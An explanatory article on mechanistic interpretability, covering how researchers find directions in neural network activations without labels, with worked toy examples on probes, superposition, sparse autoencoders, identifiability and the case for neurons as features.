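# Finding features in neural networks without knowing in advance what they mean

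## What is a feature, and why look for one before knowing its meaning?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but they don't choose what the network learns to represent between input and output, and the finished weights aren't labelled with what they represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the network's internal computations after training to work out which properties of the input it represents, and in what form. Most methods for locating such a property require a person to name it and collect examples of it first, but others start without the name or without the examples.

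### Activations, neurons and directions

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new one, and the list that a layer produces for a given input is its activation. In a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token has its own activation at every layer. The layers share a running vector, the residual stream, to which each of them adds its output. After layer ℓ the stream therefore holds

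h_ℓ = h_0 + (the sum of everything that layers 1 to ℓ added),

where h_0 is the vector that stands for the token at the start. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point to this sum as what lets researchers split a transformer's computation into contributions from its parts. Some of those parts, the attention heads, move information between tokens. Others, the multi-layer perceptrons, work on each token separately, and their hidden units are the neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result.

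Nothing guarantees that a property of the text gets a neuron to itself. Take an invented layer with only two neurons, of a type that can go negative, and four inputs:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Projection on (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English statement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English question | 8 | −6 | 0 |
| French statement | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| French question | 11 | −2 | 5 |

No cut-off on neuron 1 separates French (3 and 11) from English (0 and 8), and no cut-off on neuron 2 does either (4 and −2 for French, 0 and −6 for English). But changing the text from English to French adds (3, 4) to the activation for both statements and questions. Dividing that vector by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one, or direction. To measure how strongly an activation points along a direction, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, which gives the projection.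 For the French question, the projection is 0.6 × 11 + 0.8 × (−2) = 5. It is 5 for both French inputs and 0 for both English ones, so the layer does represent the language of the text, but along a direction that combines both neurons.

The same arithmetic also works in reverse, so adding (3, 4) to the activation of the English question gives (11, −2), the activation of the French one. Researchers do this to real models in a technique called steering. They add some multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and watch how the output changes.

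The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent properties as directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found properties that a network spreads over curved surfaces or over several interacting groups of dimensions. The structure of the residual stream is a further reason to think in directions. In theory, no operation there treats one coordinate differently from the rest, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and leave the computation unchanged. However, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* found that individual coordinates do have some special significance in practice, and provisionally attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm.

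A feature is a property that the network itself represents and uses, whether or not anyone has a word for it, while a concept is a property that a person can state in words. Researchers use the word "feature" more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits (small subnetworks that carry out a task) among the things they call features, and attributes the inconsistent usage to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

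### What a labelled probe can and cannot find

The usual tool for finding a direction is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. Someone first labels inputs as having or lacking the property. The simplest probe then averages the activations in each class and subtracts one average from the other. In the example, the French inputs average (7, 1) and the English ones (4, −3). The difference is (3, 4), which is the right direction, and a cut-off at a projection of 2.5 sorts all four inputs correctly. Other probes fit the direction by logistic regression, but they need the same labels.

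The examples must also be well chosen. Suppose the only French examples were questions and the only English examples were statements. The difference of the means would then be (11, −2), and along that line an English question would score about 8.9 and a French statement 2.2. The probe would classify its training examples perfectly but would mostly be detecting questions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list the need for carefully chosen data as one of the two main difficulties of probing. The other is that a probe establishes only a correlation, which doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

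A probe also finds only what somebody was already looking for, and more careful labelling cannot remove this limit. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. A person might do such sums by carrying, but the network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. Since nobody expected it, probably nobody would have made labelled examples of its intermediate quantities.

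Other properties are easy to name but lack labels. For example, we might want to know whether a network represents a scientific claim as true when experts disagree about it. Any labels would record the labeller's opinion, so the probe would learn to predict that opinion. The lack of labels matters most where networks do better than people. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a system that outperforms human-designed tools in some science presumably represents something about the world that we do not yet know, and they suggest looking at protein folding.

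### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Early work on interpreting image models neuron by neuron found that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are a reason to look for directions instead of reading each neuron separately.

Polysemanticity can have a harmless cause. Both neurons in the table respond to language and to questions, but the layer holds only these two properties and their directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes would give each property its own neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a 45-degree rotation, which mixes the neurons' responses but loses no information.

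Superposition is the bolder hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. Shi and colleagues work through the case of three directions spaced 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, the projection onto its own direction is 1 and the projection onto each of the other two is −½. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes the two false readings, so all three features can be recovered exactly, provided that only one is active at a time. If two are active together, the projection onto each of their directions is only ½. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as when no feature is active. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, as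 most topics are absent from most sentences.

A second example from Shi and colleagues shows why a weak result from a linear probe is poor evidence that a property is absent. Two independent features share a single number, which one raises by 1 and the other lowers by 1. Each feature is present in one input out of a hundred. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are.

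In 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks that stored features this way, and superposition became the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons. It is also the main reason researchers began to train sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that search for more directions than the layer has dimensions. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and it is now disputed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the wrong explanation for the field's classic image model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) find in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

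### What counts as unknown

In *Position*, a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) call a concept unknown when the researcher cannot specify beforehand that it answers the question. The concept itself may be familiar. In their example, a study of which headlines attract clicks, the researcher knew what surprise is but not that surprise, out of all the things one could say about a headline, predicts the clicks. Peng and colleagues describe the concept as an input to the method when someone asks whether a text mentions dogs, and as an output when someone asks what predicts engagement.

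A network might also rely on a property that people have no word for, and perhaps no concept of. Barez and colleagues allow for such machine-specific concepts, which are coherent, reusable units of information without a natural human description, and say that research has barely explored them. A search that starts from labels cannot find these concepts, but one that starts from activations might. Someone would then have to recognise what it had found.

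### Locating, naming and validating

Finding a feature involves three questions with separate answers: where in the network it is, what it means, and whether the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues call the corresponding research steps decomposition, description and validation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) uses philosophers' terms to distinguish location from meaning. "Feature" can refer to a vehicle, the internal state that carries information, or to a content, what that state stands for. A method can find a vehicle without identifying its content. For example, it may find a direction that clearly separates some inputs from others for no reason anyone can state.

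A feature's name can be convincing and still be worthless. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because its statistics were flawed, a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research has the same problem, because probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

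The two-neuron layer can also show that a network may encode a property without using it. Suppose the next layer computes only 0.8 × neuron 1 − 0.6 × neuron 2. The result is 10 for both questions and 0 for both statements. Steering by (3, 4) changes it by 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. A probe would still identify the text's language without error, and the direction would have an accurate name, but nothing downstream would depend on the direction, so by the definition above it would not be a feature of that network.

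Steering can succeed without revealing everything about how a model represents a property. Barez and colleagues cite a direction in the residual stream that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but warn that it may not be the only structure, or the whole structure, by which the model represents refusal. Shi and colleagues accordingly grade claims about features on six levels. The first requires a decoder that predicts the property better than a guess that ignores the activations. The second requires reading the property accurately; the third, recovering the direction itself; and the fourth, reconstructing the activation well enough to replace the original without changing the model's behaviour. The fifth requires interventions that change behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth requires an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions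 it was not fitted to. The levels do not form a strict hierarchy. For instance, a property can be read with high accuracy even when the data do not determine the underlying directions.

There are three ways to find a feature without labelled examples of it. The first, unlabelled search, collects activations on many ordinary inputs and looks for directions that describe them compactly. Researchers then have to work out what each direction means. The second uses relations between concepts. The standard example is truth. Because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, one can look for a direction whose values follow that rule without knowing which statements are true. Someone still has to construct the pairs, as Sharkey and colleagues note of the best-known method of this kind. The third is to train a known concept into the network and observe which parts respond. Since the experimenter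 knows the meaning from the start and only has to find the location, this approach can also test a search method against a known answer.

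## How can directions be found without labels?

The oldest method that doesn't use labels is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The first principal component of a set of activations x is the unit vector u that maximizes the variance of the projections u·x. Each later component maximizes the variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones, until no dimensions remain.

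If the four inputs in the earlier two-neuron example are equally common, this method finds both directions exactly, without any labels. The first component is (0.8, −0.6), which separates questions from statements and has a variance of 25. The second is (0.6, 0.8), the direction for French, with a variance of 6.25.

But that layer is unusually convenient because its two properties occur independently, their directions are at right angles, and one varies more than the other. Suppose instead that 40% of the inputs are English statements, 40% are French questions, and the other two kinds make up 10% each. The first component then turns about 19 degrees towards the French direction, so it mixes the two properties. If the properties are independent but have equal variance, every direction in the plane has the same variance, and the method has no basis for choosing one.

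Superposition makes things worse. In coordinates, the three overlapping directions from the earlier example are

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Three features can have directions 120° apart in a plane. If each input activates one of them with strength 1, and all three are equally common, the variance is ½ in every direction. Principal component analysis then cannot locate the features, and it could return only two components anyway. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, list among the method's limits that its directions must be at right angles and that it misses concepts that don't affect the variance.

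Clustering, which sorts activations into groups of near neighbours, does better here. It would find three tight groups, one along each direction. But when several features are active together, each combination forms its own group, and 100 features with three active at a time give 161,700 combinations.

Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid this by letting an activation belong to several groups at once. Each group has a direction and a cut-off, like a probe, but training adjusts them without labels, favouring groupings in which each patch of an image belongs to few groups. The method also distinguishes the direction used to read a concept from the direction along which the network writes it. Suppose a network writes one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). Projecting on (1, 0) picks up 0.6 of the second feature as well as the first. Taking the dot product with (1, −0.75) instead gives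 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. On synthetic data the method recovered the true pairs of directions where earlier methods had failed. In image networks its directions often scored higher on interpretability measures than those from other unlabelled methods. Most work on language models uses a different approach.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small added network that learns to copy activations while using only a few of its hidden units at a time. These hidden units are called latents, and each has a direction in activation space. Together, the directions form the dictionary. The network under study stays fixed.

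Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, write the standard version as

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The first line is the encoder. It takes an activation x of d numbers, subtracts a fixed offset, and computes a weighted sum plus a bias for each of the n latents. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's value by its direction (a column of W_dec), adds up the products and restores the offset. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the average of this loss small:

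L = |x − x̂|² + λ|z|₁.

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. Without this penalty, any dictionary that spans the space could copy every activation perfectly, and there would be no basis for choosing one such dictionary over another.

Doubling the length of every direction and halving every latent halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the latents any sparser. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by fixing each direction's length. Other methods multiply each latent by the length of its direction before adding up the penalty.

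For example, suppose the autoencoder has learned d₁, d₂ and d₃, and all its biases are zero. Suppose also that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, as in Cunningham and colleagues' version, so that it computes projections onto them.

| Activation | Projections on d₁, d₂, d₃ | Latents | Copy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2d₁ | 0 |
| d₁ + d₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5(d₁ + d₂) | 0.25 |

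The autoencoder copies the vector of length 2 exactly. For the sum of two directions, it activates the right latents, but the overlap halves their values, as before. Different encoder weights wouldn't remove this interference. For the first latent to equal 1 on d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃, its weight vector would have to be orthogonal to both d₂ and d₃, and in a plane only the zero vector is.

A more elaborate method could find the correct values, 1 and 1, by using the constraints that no value is negative and at most two features are active. In general, according to Shi and colleagues, decoding with a single linear map needs a layer whose width is nearly quadratic in the number of features active at once, while sparse optimisation can work with a width that is linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

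In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several of the elaborate methods but chose the autoencoder, partly because it scales to very large datasets and partly because they worried that stronger methods might recover features the network itself cannot access. An autoencoder's encoder is built much like a multi-layer perceptron, so features that are hard for one to recover are likely to be hard for the other too. I don't think this similarity guarantees that the two fail on the same inputs, but it is a reason why a weaker method can be better for finding features the network can access.

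The penalty also shrinks the latents. With λ = 0.2, the value that minimises (2 − z)² + 0.2z is 1.9, so even the lone vector of length 2 is reconstructed with length 1.9. The penalty can also favour the wrong dictionary. Describing d₁ + d₂ correctly takes two latents with the value 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ, but a fourth latent pointing along the sum could describe it alone with a penalty of λ. If two features often occur together, the dictionary with the lowest total penalty may therefore contain their combination.

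### From 512 neurons to 34 million latents

Cunningham and colleagues trained their autoencoders mainly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. They compared the learned dictionary with individual coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose projections are statistically independent. For 150 directions from each method, a language model wrote a description and then used it to predict when the direction would be active. In the early layers of the residual stream, predictions were much better for the dictionary's directions than for the others. By layer 4 they were about as good as those for independent component analysis, and in the final layer the dictionary had hardly any advantage. This could be a weakness of the autoencoder or of the scoring, since late features may be easier to describe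 by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them.

A second test, which didn't depend on descriptions, had the model complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to ___". The researchers edited the model's activations to make it answer as if the sentence had contained a different name. Editing along dictionary directions took fewer changes than editing along principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty didn't do better than principal components, which suggests that the advantage came from sparsity.

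Bricken and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a single-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of the neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, but many of the latents responded to a much narrower range of text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the dictionary's training data contained only text.

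Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens, and found 2% dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million live latents out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without measures to prevent it. They initialized the encoder with the decoder's directions and added a second loss that trains dead latents to account for what the live ones miss. With these changes, only 7% died in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

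How good the copies seem depends heavily on what they are compared with. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's original activations with their dictionary's copies and measured how well the model predicted text. Compared with setting the activations to zero, the copies preserved 98.2% of the performance. But zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even poor copies score well. Compared with models trained with less computation, GPT-4 with the copies performed like one trained on 10% of GPT-4's computing budget, so the copies were evidently missing a great deal of what the model uses.

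A better copy does not always mean a better dictionary. A dictionary of 360 evenly spaced directions in the plane can copy any vector there using a single latent, with an error below 1% of the vector's length, whatever features the network has. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary of unlimited size with one active latent would copy everything perfectly and reveal no structure. Researchers choose the number of latents, usually with the computing budget in mind, and cannot tell from the loss alone which number is right.

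### Other sparsity rules

Most later versions keep the encoder and decoder but change the rule for which latents may be active. Gao and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The researcher can then choose the number of active latents directly, and no penalty shrinks the latents' values. But the half-size copy of d₁ + d₂ would remain with k = 2, because interference causes it.

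TopK allows every token the same number of latents, even though some tokens presumably need more than others. BatchTopK shares out the allowance across a batch: for B tokens it keeps the B × k largest values, wherever they fall. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold of its own, learned in training. It leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero. Here are the rules applied to two invented tokens and four latents, with k = 2 and JumpReLU thresholds of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.05:

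| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any rule | 2.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, −1.0 |
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| TopK | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 2.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 2.0, 0, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 |

JumpReLU needs a different penalty. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) penalise the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values, so weak and strong latents add the same amount to the penalty. This count changes only in jumps, so its slope can't guide training, and they use an approximate slope near each threshold instead. The researcher can also set a target for the count, and the penalty is then based on the squared distance from that target.

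Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, change the reconstruction term. *VFUSE* (2026) gives the loss as a weighted sum

Σᵢ wᵢ |x − x̂⁽ⁱ⁾|²,

where x̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is a copy made from only the first mᵢ latents, and the sizes m₁ < m₂ < … end with the full dictionary. The earliest latents have to produce a decent copy alone, which pushes them towards broad properties and leaves finer distinctions to the later ones.

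All of these remain in use. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK on models of up to 8 billion parameters, with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents. Researchers who can't train their own autoencoders can download sets of trained ones. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses two such sets: Llama Scope, which uses JumpReLU, and Gemma Scope 2, which combines JumpReLU with the Matryoshka loss. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to about a million latents per dictionary.

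Sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a model's activations, have several variants. A transcoder receives the input of a multi-layer perceptron and learns to predict the output, so its latents describe a step of computation. Crosscoders use one set of latents for several layers or several models. McDougall and colleagues gave some autoencoders a short second round of training, in which the loss includes how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. An error that changes the next-word prediction is therefore penalized more than an equally large one that has no effect.

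### Searches without a dictionary

Apart from such fine-tuning, autoencoder training doesn't take into account what later layers do with an activation. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage, because those effects can then serve as an independent check. A perturbation search uses the effects to find directions. It adds a vector of fixed length to the activations at some layer, measures how much the activations in later layers change, and adjusts the vector to maximize that change. Repeating the search while excluding the directions already found gives perturbations with different effects, and the model's output under each perturbation suggests what that perturbation does.

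In the two-neuron example, the next layer computed only 0.8 × neuron 1 − 0.6 × neuron 2. Adding a unit vector (a, b) to the activations changes this output by 0.8a − 0.6b, which is largest, at 1, for (0.8, −0.6). The search therefore finds the direction for questions but misses the one for French, which nothing downstream uses. An autoencoder, by contrast, would have to represent both directions to copy the activations.

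Mack, Panickssery and Turner applied this idea to language models in 2026. According to *Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), they optimised perturbations without labels and learned small additions to the model's weights that brought out interpretable behaviours. However, a large effect isn't always meaningful, because a strong perturbation can produce activations that ordinary text never does, and the model's response to them may not reflect anything it normally represents.

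Mallavarapu and Gu's own method is simpler and needs no training. They have the model answer one prompt 30 times, with enough randomness that the answers vary. They average the second-to-last layer's activations over the tokens of each answer, then run principal component analysis on the 30 averages. Since the prompt never changes, the largest components should reflect differences in how the model answers. They take the top two components, steer the model in both directions along each, and have a second language model name the main stylistic difference in one word. They keep the steering moderate because stronger steering can make the text repetitive or ungrammatical.

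To test the axes, the researchers asked people which stylistic controls they would want for each of 20 prompts, then compared the axes with the 245 distinct answers. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, 72.8% of the axes matched a requested control. The axes covered 43.6% of each person's requests on average, out of a possible maximum of about 51.7% with two axes per prompt. People also compared the texts from the two ends of each axis, and in 75.6% of ratings they judged the label mostly or highly accurate. When the researchers repeated the sampling with nine different random seeds, 82.5% of the axes reappeared.

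These figures are encouraging, but the matching was fairly lenient. A label counted as correct if a text-comparison model rated it similar enough to a request, so "snarkiness" could match "sarcasm", and a common word such as "formality" would have a good chance of matching on many prompts. As a control, the researchers ran the same analysis on numerical summaries of the answers' text instead of the model's activations. Only 38.4% of those axes matched, and most reflected length or vocabulary. The activations therefore added something, though a harder test would be to have a language model read the 30 answers and list their main differences.

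The method also failed on one model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Only 35.3% of its axes matched, apparently because its answers varied most in structure and formatting, and this variation took up the top two components. Style may have been present in a component that the method discarded. This is an old weakness of principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, whether or not they are interesting.

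### What must be true for recovery to be possible

Each of these searches returns directions, but they may not be the right ones. Identifiability is the mathematical question of whether a search could find the right ones, even with unlimited data. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats concepts as hidden variables that generate the activations. A concept is identifiable if no other description of the hidden variables, apart from a trivial relabelling, would fit the same data.

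One of their examples shows how badly this can fail. Suppose an activation takes only two values, u and v, each half the time. In one account, three-quarters of the inputs contain concept a, which produces u two times out of three and v otherwise, and the rest contain b, which always produces v. In another, half the inputs contain c, which always produces u, and half contain d, which always produces v. Both accounts predict the same data, but when v appears, a and b are equally likely under the first, while d is certain under the second. No amount of data can settle which account is right, so choosing between them requires an assumption.

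For sparse dictionaries, Squires and Ravikumar derive a classic guarantee from their framework. It assumes that activations are exact linear combinations of concept directions, with at most s concepts active at a time, and that every combination of s concepts can occur with freely varying strengths. It also needs a condition on the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If

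spark > 2s,

then the data determine the directions, up to their order and scale.

The three directions in the plane have a spark of 3, because any two are independent but d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0. With one concept active at a time, the condition holds, since 3 > 2. With two active, the spark would have to be at least 5, which is impossible for three or more directions in a plane. For example, if strengths may be negative, d₁ + d₂ is the same vector as −d₃, so one active concept can look exactly like two. In a space of d dimensions, any d + 1 directions are dependent, so the guarantee can cover at most d/2 active concepts, or 256 for Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions.

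Independent component analysis instead assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, that there are no more of them than dimensions, and that at most one follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The Gaussian limit is needed because independent Gaussian variables with equal variance have the same distribution however the axes are rotated, so the method couldn't identify the original directions. The limit on the number of concepts rules out superposition.

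Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the spark condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. If two latents have the same direction, the spark is at most 2, which is too low even for one active concept. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking whether a trained dictionary meets the condition, but the guarantee also depends on the other assumptions. Real activations may contain noise, curved structures or concepts that always appear together, and autoencoders' reconstructions are far from exact. Squires and Ravikumar acknowledge that it is still an open problem what can be guaranteed when the assumptions hold only approximately.

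## Are the network's own neurons already the features?

Shone and Dunlap give three observations that led researchers to stop treating a transformer's neurons as its candidate features. First, a single neuron often activates on unrelated inputs, and automatically written explanations of neurons tend to fit badly and to change with the dataset. Second, representations seem to differ from layer to layer, which makes neurons in different layers hard to compare. Third, recalling a fact seems to involve many neurons at once.

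The results from 2023 were discouraging. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Superposition would explain such results, but polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so the success of sparse autoencoders doesn't prove that superposition is the cause. From November 2025 onwards, researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic re-examined neurons with newer tools and reached much more favourable conclusions about them.

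### How a gated neuron works

In many current language models, each neuron has a gate. The neuron compares the residual-stream vector x with two learned vectors, g and u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The gate input g·x therefore determines whether the neuron can be strongly active, while u·x sets the sign and affects the strength. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is the same vector for every input.

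| Gate input g·x | Other input u·x | Activation a | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 5.7w |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −5.7w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | −0.28w |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | 0.28w |

When the gate is open, the neuron can push the stream strongly in the direction of w or in the opposite direction. Cammarata calls these two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately because they may have different functions.

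The SiLU nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating a layer's neurons would generally change the result, unlike rotating the residual stream. This makes the neurons a less arbitrary set of directions than the stream's coordinates, though it doesn't guarantee that each neuron is a feature.

### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

This distinction affected earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that previous work used the coordinates of the multi-layer perceptron's output as the baseline. Each of those coordinates is a mixture, because the layer has already added up the vectors a × w from all its neurons. They used the activations a instead.

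Their main test was of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model had to continue with "have" rather than "has". The researchers paired each sentence with a version whose subject was switched between singular and plural. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to select neurons and 40 others to evaluate the selection. They measured m, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

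Switching off neurons one at a time would take a separate run for each, so they estimated each neuron's contribution as

(a on the original sentence − a on its partner) × (change in m per unit change in a).

The second factor is a gradient, which is reliable only for small changes in a nonlinear network. Arora and colleagues therefore computed it in a simplified version of the model, which holds the attention weights, the normalisation and part of each SiLU at their values for the sentence in question. They then kept the neurons with the largest contributions, set the others to their average activations and ran the original model. The selected neurons form the circuit, and its faithfulness is

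(m with only the circuit intact − m with everything averaged) / (m in the full model − m with everything averaged).

If the full model scored the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, the averaged model scored them equally and the circuit alone scored the right verb 3.8 points higher, faithfulness would be 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving the rest intact. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the same ratio should then be close to 0.

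Using activations instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With the better gradient method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, making the neuron circuits about as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders. This count treats a neuron at two different tokens as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons in total. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the result.

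A harder task required an intermediate step, such as working out which state a city is in before naming the state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, including the step from city to state, and could change the model's answer by steering them.

The small circuits don't mean that 200 neurons are enough to process a sentence, because the two sentences in a pair differ only in grammatical number, and whatever they have in common cancels out of the estimate. Selecting neurons this way also requires a kind of label, since someone has to choose the contrast, even though the neurons themselves are defined without labels. Arora and colleagues got similar results when they estimated contributions without the partner sentences, but they still had to specify which two verb forms to compare.

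### The classic examples, reconsidered

Cammarata argues more broadly that researchers, himself included, misread the examples that had convinced them of superposition. The best known is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the essay.

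Another example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature appeared to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, and they interpreted this as a way of storing the feature so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind, and a single circuit is a weak basis for a theory about networks in general.

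Cammarata's retraining experiments are better evidence because they test a prediction of superposition, that a network with too few neurons should put unrelated things together. He trained versions of the image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had coarser categories instead of unrelated combinations. One neuron in a small network might cover many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds. He had also changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after these changes, with the same model size and training data.

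These percentages describe an improved network. When he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers still came out messy. Cammarata followed some of the least legible neurons during training and saw them expand step by step to related patterns, which he calls recursive generalization. For instance, a language-model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Such explanations could be spurious, since a person can link almost any two things through enough intermediate steps. Watching the neuron acquire the steps in that order is a useful check, because it could have developed differently.

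For language models, Cammarata roughly estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He stresses that these figures depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated responses occurred where the next word was "boat", but the researchers' tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text.

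The models, the tools and the standard for calling a neuron interpretable all changed between the two estimates, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much more interpretable neurons have become.

### Pruning, modes and descriptions

Goodfire followed the essay with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer's neurons belong to groups called experts and a router selects a few experts for each token. For each token and layer, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.

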